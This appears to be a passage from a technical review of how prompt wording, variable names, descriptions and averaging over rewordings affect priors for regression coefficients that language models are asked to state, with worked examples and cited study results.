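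This ranking combines measurements of advice, risk ratings and probabilities, and only the tests by Zou and Liu involved priors for coefficients. Framing would be easy to test on such priors because the correct result is known in advance. If a regression model predicts survival instead of death, the log-odds change sign, so every coefficient should too. A language model asked for both priors should therefore give opposite centres and identical widths. Any further difference larger than the variation between repeats would be an effect of framing.

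## Which words in a description does the model rely on?

The rewordings so far were meant to keep the information in a prompt the same. To find out which words an answer depends on, researchers can instead change one part of that information. If the answer changes to match, the model was using that part.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) explains odd model behaviour by changing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. In one example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, for example as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The calculation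 was the same, so the names "max" and "min" had caused the error.

Removing the feature names, as in an anonymised description, shows whether they matter but also makes the prompt vaguer. Shuffling the names among the features avoids this problem because the prompt keeps all its words. Any systematic change in the prior then comes from which name goes with which feature.

### An illustration with one renamed column

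Suppose an analyst wants to predict house prices from data that includes a standardised column for the age of each building. Older houses sell for less, and the column's true coefficient is −0.3. When the prompt calls the column "building age", a language model outputs a prior for the coefficient with a centre of −0.3 and a width of 0.1.

Someone then relabels the column "year built" but leaves the ages in it. A later year means a newer house, so the model now states a centre of +0.3 with the same width. The true coefficient is still −0.3, which is six widths away from the prior's centre.

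With 20 measurements and $\sigma = 1$, the prior's share of the posterior is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + 20 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.83,$$

and the posterior's centre is on average

$$0.83 \times 0.3 + 0.17 \times (-0.3) \approx 0.20.$$

The estimate still has the wrong sign, and it would take 100 measurements just to bring it to zero. The uninformative prior would give about −0.29 after 20 measurements.

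The model's answer was right for the label it received. If the column had contained the year of construction, the coefficient would have been +0.3.

### Descriptions on the wrong columns

Zou and Liu tested whether a real prior changes with the descriptions in this way. They used eight features to predict the logarithm of the price in 1,434 sales of one- to three-family houses that New York City recorded between 20 May and 30 June 2026. The sales are too recent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to have memorised them, but it may well have learned that larger houses cost more.

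With the real names and descriptions, Gemini's prior had a displacement of 0.45, compared with 0.68 for a prior centred at zero. After 20 rows of data, its typical prediction error was 10% lower than the uninformative prior's and 5.8% lower than the best classical prior's. The advantage over the best classical prior had disappeared by 100 rows.

Zou and Liu then gave the columns neutral names and attached every description to a wrong column. They compared the new centres with the original ones in two ways, once matching them by description and once by column. The difference between the two correlations is

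$$D = r_{\text{description}} - r_{\text{column}}.$$

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

| Column | Original description | Original centre | Shuffled description | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | floor area | 0.5 | building age | −0.2 |
| 2 | building age | −0.2 | lot size | 0.3 |
| 3 | lot size | 0.3 | floor area | 0.5 |

Floor area has a centre of 0.5 wherever it appears, and the other two descriptions also keep their own centres, so the correlation by description is 1. The correlation by column is −0.5, which gives $D = 1.5$. A model that ignored the descriptions would produce positive and negative values of $D$ about equally often.

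In a pilot, the correlations were 0.96 by description and 0.14 by column, but the planned statistical test was inconclusive. Zou and Liu therefore ran 20 new shuffles, and $D$ was positive in all of them. If the descriptions had no influence, the chance of this would be $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. They also tried moving only some of the eight descriptions, and the more they moved, the less the new centres resembled the original ones column by column.

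Zou and Liu used one shuffled prior in the regression to measure the damage. Its displacement was 1.09, so it was further from the truth than a prior centred at zero. Its centres form a vector of length 0.98, and the true coefficients one of length 0.68. If the two were completely unrelated, we would expect a displacement of about

$$\sqrt{0.98^2 + 0.68^2} \approx 1.19.$$

Shuffling had therefore removed most of the useful information. The prediction error after 20 rows was 10% higher than with the uninformative prior.

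A simple check against the data would usually have caught the problem. The check accepts a prior only if its centre is at least as close to a rough estimate from the data as zero is. The shuffled prior passed in at most 2.5% of samples. However, the correct prior passed in only 45% of samples with 20 rows, so the check also rejects many good priors.

### When names and descriptions disagree

A column's name and its description usually give the same information. To see which influences the model more, Zou and Liu kept the real names and shuffled only the one-line descriptions. They ran about 20 shuffles for each of their 28 problems and collected one reply per shuffle.

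The prior hardly changed in 17 problems, with a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the new and original centres. The contrast is clearest in the New York sales, because the same descriptions had determined the prior when the names were neutral. In the next table, a prior "follows the descriptions" when $D$ is positive.

| Dataset | Column names | Shuffles where the prior followed the descriptions | Displacement before shuffling | After shuffling |
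|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York sales | neutral | 20 of 20 | 0.45 | 1.09 (one prior) |
| New York sales | real | none | 0.45 | 0.50 (median) |
| Building energy | X1 to X8 | 16 of 20 | 1.04 | 1.39 (median) |
| Building energy, second copy | readable | 6 of 20 | 1.18 | 1.44 (median) |

The building-energy data come from a public collection that labels the features X1 to X8 and the target Y1. These labels carry no information about the buildings, so the descriptions had more influence. In the worst shuffle, the resulting prior gave a prediction error 53% higher than the uninformative prior's.

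The same dataset also appears in another collection with readable names, and there the prior followed the wrong descriptions much less often. This is close to a controlled comparison, although the target also has a readable name in the second copy. The readable names mostly kept the prior from following the wrong descriptions, but displacement still rose in that copy, so the contradictory text still made the prior worse.

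These results show whether the model relies on a column's name or its description when the two conflict. They don't show that descriptions are useless when the two agree. If a column is called "wall_area" and its description is about the roof, a person would also have to decide which to believe, and might reasonably choose the name.

An unchanged prior can also mean that neither source helped. On a problem called kin8nm, the displacement was 0.65 with the true descriptions, with shuffled ones and with no names at all, the same as a prior centred on zero would give. On a dataset about fish toxicity, shuffling the descriptions reduced the median displacement from 0.68 to 0.46, apparently because Gemini's associations with the correct words were misleading.

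Correlation also does not measure changes in size. Doubling every centre leaves the correlation at 1 but can make the prior much worse. Some priors from single replies had the right direction but still gave errors up to 80% higher than the uninformative prior's, because the sizes and widths varied from reply to reply.

### Do larger models also rely on names?

Zou and Liu ran all their shuffling tests on the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested five larger models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. They showed the models a few rows of data and had them predict the target for new rows rather than state priors.

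The table shows how much names improved predictions on 20 scientific datasets when the models had five example rows. The measure is $R^2$, which is 1 when predictions are perfect and 0 when they are only as accurate as always guessing the average.

| Names in the prompt | Gain in median $R^2$ over no names |
|---|---|
| Correct names for the features and the target | 0.343 |
| Correct feature names only | 0.334 |
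| Correct target name only | 0.063 |
| Correct names, but values multiplied by hidden factors | 0.234 |
| Feature names shuffled | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Shuffling removed nearly all of the benefit, even though the prompt still contained every correct word. The feature names accounted for most of the gain, perhaps because a list of features often reveals what the target is. Explicitly telling the model to treat the names as informative added only 0.014.

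Ma and colleagues also ran a real version of the renaming example. One of their 25 tasks concerns how far a beam bends under a load. A beam twice as deep as it is wide bends a quarter as much as the same beam laid on its side, so it matters which column is the depth. But the depth and the width were equal in every example row, so the models could distinguish them only by the column names.

Swapping the two names moved the predictions in the expected direction in 92.1% of 2,500 comparisons and fully reversed the predicted relationship in 68.6%. With neutral labels, the models typically showed no preference.

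Real data can override a wrong name, but how quickly it does so depends on the model. When Ma and colleagues added example rows that contradicted the names, the names still determined 81% of the outcome on average for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Misleading names have a similar effect when models read computer code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed variables and functions without changing what the programs did. The models, mostly older ones such as GPT-3.5-turbo, often described the programs as doing what the new names suggested. The effect was smaller when nearby code made the answer clear. A request for a prior contains no data that could determine the answer, so we should expect names to matter a great deal there.

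### Problems with an unstated formula

Because a model's training data could include a tutorial that gives the coefficients of a public dataset, Zou and Liu constructed three problems whose coefficients appear in no existing text. The problems concern the pressure loss along a pipe, the speed at which a small particle sinks in a fluid, and a firm's production costs. The prompt described the setting and the range of each feature but did not give the formula. Some features were irrelevant, with a true coefficient of zero.

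Gemini gave every relevant feature the correct sign and every irrelevant one a centre of exactly zero. The sizes were less accurate.

| Problem | Correlation with the derived coefficients | Displacement from the derived coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in a pipe | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Sinking particle | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Production costs | 0.93 | 0.58 |

These priors were still useful with little data. After 20 rows, their errors were 5.4% and 7.2% lower on two of the problems than those of a classical prior that estimates a separate width for each coefficient, and about the same on the third. By 50 rows the advantage was gone.

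Sizes are harder than signs because they depend on the ranges as well as the formula. The sinking speed is proportional to the square of the particle's diameter and inversely proportional to the fluid's viscosity. If we take logarithms and hold everything else fixed,

$$\log(\text{speed}) = 2\log(\text{diameter}) - \log(\text{viscosity}) + \text{constant}.$$

Suppose that log diameter and log viscosity vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.6. Each contributes 0.6 to the spread of the target, and the standardised coefficients are 0.71 and −0.71. If the standard deviation of log diameter doubles to 0.6, the coefficients become 0.89 and −0.45. The signs stay the same, so a model can get them right using only the facts that large particles sink faster and that thick fluids slow them down.

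Stronger models also have trouble estimating the sizes of effects. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4, the names, descriptions and units of variables, told them which variables influence which, and asked for the coefficients. The three larger models gave different answers to repeated identical requests at temperature 0. On a problem about consumer spending, adding a nonexistent influence to the prompt brought GPT-5.4's answers closer to the true coefficients in all four variants tested, reducing the distance from 1.96 to between 0.90 and 1.74. If the answers were based on sound estimates of each effect, adding a false one should not improve them.

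### Is this reasoning?

A model can follow a description without reasoning. If it had memorised "floor area: positive, large" and "building age: negative, small", its answers would still move with the descriptions, and it would pass the New York test in all 20 shuffles.

Problems that don't state the formula are harder to solve from memory alone. Zou and Liu interpret the results on them as evidence of reasoning about signs and zeros, though not about sizes. That is reasonable, but the signs could also come from familiar facts, such as wide pipes losing less pressure than narrow ones. The model may also be able to recognise an irrelevant feature without a derivation.

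A better test would change only the ranges in the prompt. In the simplified sinking-particle example, if the spread of log diameter doubles, a model that derives its answer should raise the coefficient for diameter from 0.71 to 0.89 and shrink the one for viscosity. A model that relies on remembered associations would probably change neither coefficient much.

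## When does a fuller description help, and when does it fail?

In the artificial task, one added sentence cut GPT-3.5-turbo's error by a factor of about 100. Whether a longer description helps depends on what the extra text contains. This table gives examples of text an analyst could add to a request for priors about house prices.

| Added text | Example | Should the prior change? |
|---|---|---|
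| A fact about the quantity | Houses near the railway sell for less | Yes, unless the model already knew |
| A definition of what the prompt asks for | Each coefficient is the effect of a feature with the others held fixed | Yes, if the model had another quantity in mind |
| An instruction on how to answer | Consider each feature in turn, then reply in JSON | Not much |
| Irrelevant material | The spreadsheet has 14 tabs | No |

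### Facts the model may already know

Capstick and colleagues tested expert facts on their private dataset of urinary tract infections, which has ten features from home sensors and 371 labelled days from 78 people. They added three sentences to the description, stating that patients with more previous infections are more likely to get another, and that someone with an infection wakes more at night and uses the bathroom more.

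GPT-3.5-turbo's priors for the three matching features moved in the stated direction, but the predictions improved only slightly. Capstick and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the model's earlier priors, which already leaned towards positive effects for all three.

The sentences give the direction of an effect but not its size. Suppose one model's prior for a coefficient has a centre of 0 and a width of 1, while another's has a centre of 0.3 and a width of 0.2, which puts a 93% probability on the coefficient being positive. Information that the coefficient is definitely positive then removes the negative part of both distributions.

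| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vague prior, centre (width) | 0 (1) | 0.80 (0.60) |
| Informed prior, centre (width) | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.33 (0.18) |

The same sentence greatly helps the first model but barely helps the second. In the artificial task, GPT-3.5-turbo could not have learned the coefficients beforehand, so the added facts helped much more.

(The three facts come from the group's own earlier paper on detecting these infections with remote monitoring. If some of the same patients were in both studies, the prior would contain part of the evidence in the data, and the posterior would count it twice.)

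Models don't always adjust their estimates in the right direction when they receive more evidence. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes 96 items in which a probability should steadily rise or fall as evidence is added. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, broke this rule in 27% to 47% of cases. Some of these reversals may be random, because a model's answers vary when a question is repeated, and two answers that differ by less than this variation will often come out in the wrong order.

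### The same facts, already worked out

Facts can also make a model's probabilities less consistent with each other. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible outcomes into four bins, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session.

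In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one bin, 0.3833 to the next and 0.8167 to the two together, although the first two add up to 0.7833. Someone betting at these odds could buy a bet on each bin, sell a bet on the two together, and make 0.0334 whatever happened. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the total stake, here three bets of one unit each, which gives about 0.011.

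This number is easier to interpret as the least that each probability must be allowed to move for all of them to become consistent. Here, moving each of the three by 1.1 percentage points is enough.

The open model GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.2 percentage points with the basic prompt. Andrews and Sarkar then changed the information in the prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Effect on inconsistency |
|---|---|
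| How many of the 60 returns fell in each bin | Lower |
| The company's name | Somewhat higher |
| The name and a recent headline about the company | Much higher |

The counts helped even though the model could have worked them out from the returns in the prompt. Similarly, the equation helped more than the three sentences in the artificial task. The headline is new information, but it does not come with a number, and the model may have weighted it differently in each of the 14 separate sessions.

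A headline could make a set of probabilities less coherent and still improve the accuracy of a forecast. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) tested accuracy on questions about events after the models' training data ended. Adding news improved the forecasts in some subject areas and worsened them in others. They attribute the failures to models giving rumours too much weight, favouring the latest events, and drifting from the intended meaning of a term in the question.

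### More detail about one building

Only one study has varied the amount of background in a request for priors about a real object. In *Investigating the Effects of Prompt Design on LLM-Generated Priors for Bayesian Calibration* (2026), Bai and Wang asked GPT-4o for priors on four quantities in an energy model of a university building in Syracuse, New York: equipment power, lighting power, fan efficiency, and the temperature at which cooling starts.

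The shortest prompt described a medium-sized educational facility in Syracuse that opens on weekdays. A longer one added the size, the opening hours and an environmental certificate, and identified the building as a student centre. The longest also listed what was on each floor, such as a bookstore and laboratories. Bai and Wang updated each prior with 36 months of electricity bills and predicted the next 12.

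The shortest prompt did best, with a typical error of 4.7% and 95% intervals that were 36% narrower than those from the longest prompt. Its intervals contained 11 of the 12 monthly values, while the longest prompt's contained all 12. With so few months, correct 95% intervals could easily have produced either result.

The priors that Bai and Wang report don't fit well with their conclusion that too much detail made the priors too narrow. For equipment power, the longest prompt gave a wider prior than the shortest. For lighting, the widths were the same. Only the cooling temperature fits their explanation. The results for the fans are contradictory. According to the text, the short and medium prompts gave the same prior, but the reported distance between those two priors is large, while the distance between the medium and long ones is small.

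One of the measures also favours wide priors automatically. Bai and Wang count a quantity as settled once its posterior width is less than half its prior width. For a normal prior of width $\tau$ and measurements with noise $\sigma$, this requires

$$n > \frac{3\sigma^2}{\tau^2},$$

so doubling the prior's width cuts the number of measurements needed to a quarter, whether or not the estimate is any good.

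The result may also reflect a mismatch between the real building and the energy model, which used a standard medium-sized office as a stand-in. Details about a bookstore and a dining area might have given GPT-4o a better idea of the real building but made it worse at estimating the values that would make an office model fit that building's bills. The longest prompt also changed GPT-4o's role and suggested an extra type of distribution, so the added facts were not the only difference. Because the analysis covered one building and used one reply per prompt, the study shows that more detail can coincide with worse results but does not establish the cause.

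### Saying what counts as an answer

A prompt can contain many facts and still not specify what kind of answer the model should give. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that such underspecified prompts account for much of the sensitivity to wording that other researchers have measured.

The study compared two styles of prompt, minimal and clear, on seven datasets. Three involve sorting texts by sentiment, topic or emotion, and four contain multiple-choice questions. A minimal prompt for sentiment gives a film review followed by "All in all, the film was". A clear one asks for the sentiment of the sentence and lists "negative" and "positive" as the only options. Each style had ten variants. The study tested five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a basic version and a version trained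 to follow instructions.

On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% between the minimal prompts and by 2–3% between the clear ones. Average accuracy was only about 3% higher with the clear prompts.

The main reason is probably that minimal prompts don't lead naturally to a label. After "the film was", the obvious next word is something like "great", not "positive". Pecher and colleagues took whichever label had the higher probability, even when all the labels were very improbable. In Llama 3.1 8B, those probabilities ranged from $10^{-5}$ down to $10^{-31}$. When probabilities are this low, a small change in wording can easily change which label ranks higher.

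The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of clarity. All ten clear prompts for the multiple-choice questions end with "Answer:", but only two of the ten minimal ones do. The others end with phrases such as "Everything points to" or have no closing phrase. The minimal prompts therefore differ more from each other, which causes some of the extra spread.

Clear instructions did worse than minimal prompts for every model on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic. They also did worse on all three sorting tasks for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B, mostly in the basic versions. Pecher and colleagues suggest that small or old models struggle with longer instructions. The AG News result may be due to a poor definition, since the clear prompts list "technology" for a category that also includes science. With either style of prompt, the most reliable remedy was to show the model two solved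 examples per category.

This is classification, where the model picks from a short list, rather than belief elicitation. Requests for priors usually specify the format already, so a fuller description helps them less. AutoElicit's prompt doesn't specify the width, but defining it doesn't seem to be enough, since Hobor and colleagues' models were overconfident even when asked for 95% intervals.

### Effects alone, and effects with the others held fixed

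A definition can also be complete and correct and still make no difference. Take standardised house prices that depend on floor area $x_1$ and the number of rooms $x_2$:

$$\text{price} = 0.6x_1 - 0.2x_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The coefficient for rooms is negative because, in two houses with the same floor area, the one with more rooms has smaller rooms. But large houses tend to have more rooms. If the correlation between the two features is 0.8, a rise of 1 in rooms brings an average rise of 0.8 in floor area, so the effect of rooms alone, ignoring floor area, is

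$$-0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.28.$$

| Feature | Effect with the other held fixed | Effect alone |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Rooms | −0.20 | 0.28 |

A regression needs the first column. A prior centred on the effects alone would have a displacement of 0.51, slightly better than the 0.63 of a prior centred at zero, although the sign for rooms is wrong.

Zou and Liu found that language models tend to state each feature's effect on its own, without accounting for the other features. This is understandable, because ordinary text is full of remarks such as "bigger houses cost more" and rarely mentions what stays fixed. To correct this, they gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a new prompt that asked for each feature's effect with the others held fixed and supplied the correlations between all the features.

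They measured the result by splitting up the error. Let $\delta$ be the list of errors in the stated centres, and $g$ the list of differences between the effects alone and the effects with the others held fixed. The share of the squared error that lies in the direction of $g$ is

$$\frac{(\delta \cdot g)^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

It equals 1 if the model reports exactly the effects alone. With eight features, an error in a random direction would average 1/8.

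On Californian housing, the share was 0.98 with the original prompt and 0.96 with the new one, and the correlation between the stated centres and the true coefficients fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73. On the New York sales, the new prompt reduced the displacement modestly, but the share in this direction rose from 0.10 to 0.42.

The instruction may simply have asked for too much arithmetic. With two features, the step from the effects alone, $m_1$ and $m_2$, to the coefficient $b_1$ is

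$$b_1 = \frac{m_1 - \rho m_2}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. With eight features it means solving eight equations together, and Zou and Liu's standard prompt asks for one sentence of reasoning per feature. A larger model, or one that can run code, might manage it, but they tried the new prompt only on this small one.

Doing the arithmetic for the model doesn't help either. When Zou and Liu converted the model's stated centres themselves, the results got worse on every dataset. This can happen because the conversion formula divides by 0.36 at a correlation of 0.8, which magnifies any error in the model's figures. Suppose the model states 0.35 for floor area and 0.40 for rooms, each about 0.1 away from the correct value for that variable on its own. The conversion returns 0.08 and 0.33, and the displacement rises from 0.65 to 0.74.

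### Instructions that make answers more consistent

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for words that make a model's answers less sensitive to phrasing. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 12,000 requests, such as coding tasks and creative writing, ten times. The rewrites included paraphrases, changes of tone, typos and added unrelated background. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, originals and rewrites, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

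Requests with high and stable scores contained more specialist terms, such as "algorithm", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". Xie and colleagues then built a tool that adds both to a prompt and tested it on 2,000 samples per task.

| Task | Change in average score | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | +9.3% | −32.6% |
| Writing code | +7.9% | −40.4% |
| Format conversion | +4.8% | −28.8% |
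| Mathematics | +3.7% | −22.8% |
| Health | −2.4% | −50.2% |
| Creative writing | −8.0% | −53.1% |

The spread fell everywhere, but it fell most in the two areas where quality dropped. Some of the added text also narrows the task. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list becomes a request for a particular sorting method. The answers vary less because the model no longer chooses the method. The equivalent for a prior would be to put the desired centre in the prompt.

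Xie and colleagues also report that requests with higher average scores have a smaller spread, which they call a scaling law. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If eleven versions of a request all score 90, the spread is zero. If one of them drops to 35 because of a typing error, the average falls to 85 and the spread rises to about 16. The scores also come from another language model, and none of the tasks asked for a probability.

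Telling the model how to reason can make its probabilities worse. Andrews and Sarkar tried a sensible procedure, telling the model to count how many of the 60 returns fall in each bin, start from those proportions, and then apply judgement. This made the probabilities much less consistent, whereas giving the model the finished counts had made them more consistent. The model had to count and judge again in each session, so an error in one session would make its answer differ from the others. Asking for Bayesian reasoning also made the results worse in Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting tests.

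### Too many requirements

Models tend to follow each instruction less reliably when a prompt contains more of them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models met requirements 98.7% of the time when each was given alone. When the prompt contained many of them together, performance on 37.5% of the requirements dropped by more than 5%. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested realistic instructions for AI agents, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each, and found that success generally declined as the instructions got longer or included more constraints.

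The chance of meeting every requirement falls as requirements are added, even if they don't interfere with each other. If a model meets each one independently with probability 0.987, it meets all $N$ with probability $0.987^N$, which is 88% for ten requirements and 12% for 160. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) counted only perfect responses to prompts with 10 to 160 rules, so part of the decline it reports would occur without interference. The drop in *What Prompts Don't Say* is better evidence of interference because it concerns single requirements.

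*What Prompts Don't Say* suggests leaving out requirements that the model meets by default. The same reasoning applies to facts the model already knows, since these lengthen the prompt and add little. However, a long prompt is not always harmful, since OpenEstimate's long quantile prompt worked about as well as its short direct one.

### Irrelevant text

Irrelevant text rarely changes a strong model's average accuracy, so its effect is easy to miss. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before test questions. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it, then subtracted the differences that repetition alone would produce. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for a set of difficult science questions, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

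| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average size of the change per question | Average drop in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

For most models, the gains from a fuller description on some questions largely cancelled the losses on others. The affected questions differed from model to model. On a broader set of questions, the changes in one model were uncorrelated with those in another, so nobody could have predicted the failures from the questions alone. Answers tended to change more where the model had been uncertain, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether they would get better or worse.

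The instability appeared not only with thousands of nonsense words but also with text that a real request for a prior might include, such as ordinary web pages and earlier, unrelated questions. It tended to grow with the length of the text. An analyst who pastes in a whole data manual when only three lines are useful takes a similar risk. More reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it.

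Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency of stated probabilities tenfold. For GPT-OSS-120B, this meant that each probability needed an adjustment of about 2 percentage points to be consistent, up from 0.2. A 2-point adjustment matters for a trader but would hardly affect most other decisions. Other models were far less consistent even with the basic prompt, and Mistral Small 3.2 needed adjustments of 20 points.

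### Details that make a story more convincing

Added detail can also make an event seem more probable when it should seem less so. The probability that two things are both true is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) \le P(A),$$

so a person cannot be more likely to be a bank teller and an activist than to be a bank teller. People often get this wrong when the description of the person fits an activist, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

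Recent models mostly avoid this error. In *OptimismBench*, each of the five models made it on 0% to 10% of the 50 items, but they may partly be recognising a famous puzzle. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on the original puzzle and on an edited version. Jev was right in all 500 answers to the original but wrong in all 500 answers to the edited version, where it gave the correct option a probability of 2% to 3%. The test covered only one model and one puzzle, but this reversal is hard to explain if Jev was applying the rule.

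The rule covers details of the event itself, not background information. Learning that a patient has been waking at night can properly raise the probability of an infection, because $P(A \mid B)$ may be larger than $P(A)$. But an infection that also causes waking at night is a narrower event, so its probability can't be higher than that of an infection of any kind. An analyst who adds a detail should make clear whether it is background information or part of the event.

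### Relevant information matters more than length

The evidence suggests that a description improves as a larger share of its text bears on the answer, and that extra length alone does not help. A sentence is worth adding if it gives the model something it doesn't already have, in a form it can use. The sentences about infections were relevant but mostly repeated information the model already had. The correlations between housing features were relevant and new, but the model couldn't use them. The counts of past returns added no new information, but they helped because they saved the model a calculation.

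This rule is based on results from classification, forecasting and general writing tasks, plus a few tests on priors. It is more a sensible default than an established law, because no study has varied length and relevance separately in a request for coefficients.

The most useful fact to include in a description is often one that contradicts the prior the model would otherwise state. If the oldest houses in a city are protected mansions that sell for more than new ones, one sentence saying so could reverse the sign of a confident prior about how age affects price, while a page of accurate local history might not change it.

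## Does averaging over many wordings give a prior that can be trusted?

Nobody can tell in advance which wording of a request will produce the best prior. Averaging the answers to many wordings avoids having to choose one, and AutoElicit does this with 100 wordings. The average depends less on any one phrase, and the spread of the answers shows how much the phrasing matters. Averaging helps more when the wordings produce different errors than when they all produce the same one.

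### What averaging removes

Suppose $K$ wordings give the centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ for a coefficient whose true value is $\beta$, and let $m$ be the average of these centres. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\mu_k-\beta)^2 = (m-\beta)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\mu_k-m)^2.$$

The left side is the squared error of a single wording's answer, averaged over all the wordings. The right side splits this into the squared error of the average answer and the spread of the answers. The spread cannot be negative, so the average answer's squared error is never larger than the left side. Averaging removes the spread but leaves the error of the average answer.

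In GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to "linear only", the stated centre for the first coefficient averaged 0.5, when the truth was 2, and varied between wordings by about 0.11. Bias therefore contributed 2.25 to the squared error and the spread between wordings contributed 0.012, so averaging removed about half a percent of the squared error.

Averaging helps more when a single wording can produce a badly wrong prior. Zou and Liu had a language model reword their prompt 20 times, collected three replies to each version from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and combined all 60 replies. The table shows how far the resulting prior centres were from the true coefficients.

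| Displacement | Californian housing | Diabetes | New York sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rewording | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Worst rewording | 1.49 | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| All 20 combined | 1.29 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Original prompt | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Prior centred at zero | 1.49 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

On the New York sales, the worst rewording gave a prior almost twice as far from the truth as one centred at zero, and combining the answers avoided most of that extra error. On the other two tasks, the worst rewording did exactly as badly as a prior centred at zero, so Gemini probably answered with zeros. The combined prior was closer to the truth than the original prompt's prior only on diabetes, and even there it predicted worse. With 20 rows of data, its error was 8% lower than the uninformative prior's, compared with 16% for the original prompt. Disagreement between rewordings probably made the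 combined prior wider, so its fairly good centre had less influence on the predictions.

### How many wordings are enough?

Capstick and colleagues rebuilt their priors from smaller sets of rewordings and compared these priors with the full mixture of 100. With 49 rewordings, made from seven system parts and seven user parts, the prior was measurably different on every dataset. With 81, it still differed on some datasets, including the artificial task.

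The predictions barely changed, even with only 16 rewordings, except for DeepSeek-R1 on breast cancer, the dataset with the most features. Capstick and colleagues suggest that most rewordings already cover the values that predict well, and that further ones mainly add unusual answers. These unusual answers change the shape of the prior but matter little once there are data.

This helps an analyst's budget, but it shows only that the result stabilizes as the number of wordings grows. It could stabilize at the wrong values. The "linear only" prior would probably have passed the same test, because nearly all its rewordings gave similar answers.

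### Two ways to combine the answers

*LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for combining the beliefs of several AI agents, names the linear pool and the logarithmic pool as the two dominant methods. A linear pool adds the densities together, as AutoElicit's mixture does. To simplify the result, the analyst can replace the mixture with one normal distribution with the same mean and total variance, so disagreement between the replies still makes the prior wider.

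A logarithmic pool, or log pool, multiplies the densities. If reply $k$ states the width $\sigma_k$, the result in the version that Zou and Liu tested is a normal distribution whose width $s$ and centre $m$ satisfy

$$\frac{1}{s^2} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}, \qquad m = s^2\sum_k \frac{\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

This is how Bayes' rule combines independent measurements, so every further reply makes the prior narrower, whether or not it agrees with the others.

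The two methods give very different results for the first coefficient under "linear only". Matching the variance combines the average stated width of 0.12, the variation of 0.05 in those widths and the variation of 0.11 in the centres:

$$s = \sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.11^2} \approx 0.17.$$

If we treat all 100 widths as 0.12, the log pool has a width of $0.12/\sqrt{100} = 0.012$. The last column of the table shows how many measurements with $\sigma = 1$ are needed to move the estimate halfway from 0.5 to the true value of 2.

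| Prior | Centre | Width | Widths from the truth | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical reply | 0.5 | 0.12 | 12.5 | 69 |
| Matched mean and variance | 0.5 | 0.17 | 9 | 35 |
| Log pool | 0.5 | 0.012 | 125 | 6,900 |

Neither method moves the centre towards 2. Matching the variance makes the prior slightly less overconfident, while the log pool makes it practically immune to data. (In another version of the log pool, the analyst raises each density to the power $1/K$ before multiplying. The width then stays at about 0.12.)

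The log pool would be correct if each stated centre were the true coefficient $\beta$ plus an independent error of the stated size. A hundred such replies would then determine the coefficient very precisely. But if all the replies share an error $b$, the pooled centre approaches $\beta + b$ as more replies are added, while the interval keeps narrowing, so the probability that it contains $\beta$ falls towards zero.

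### Errors that the wordings share

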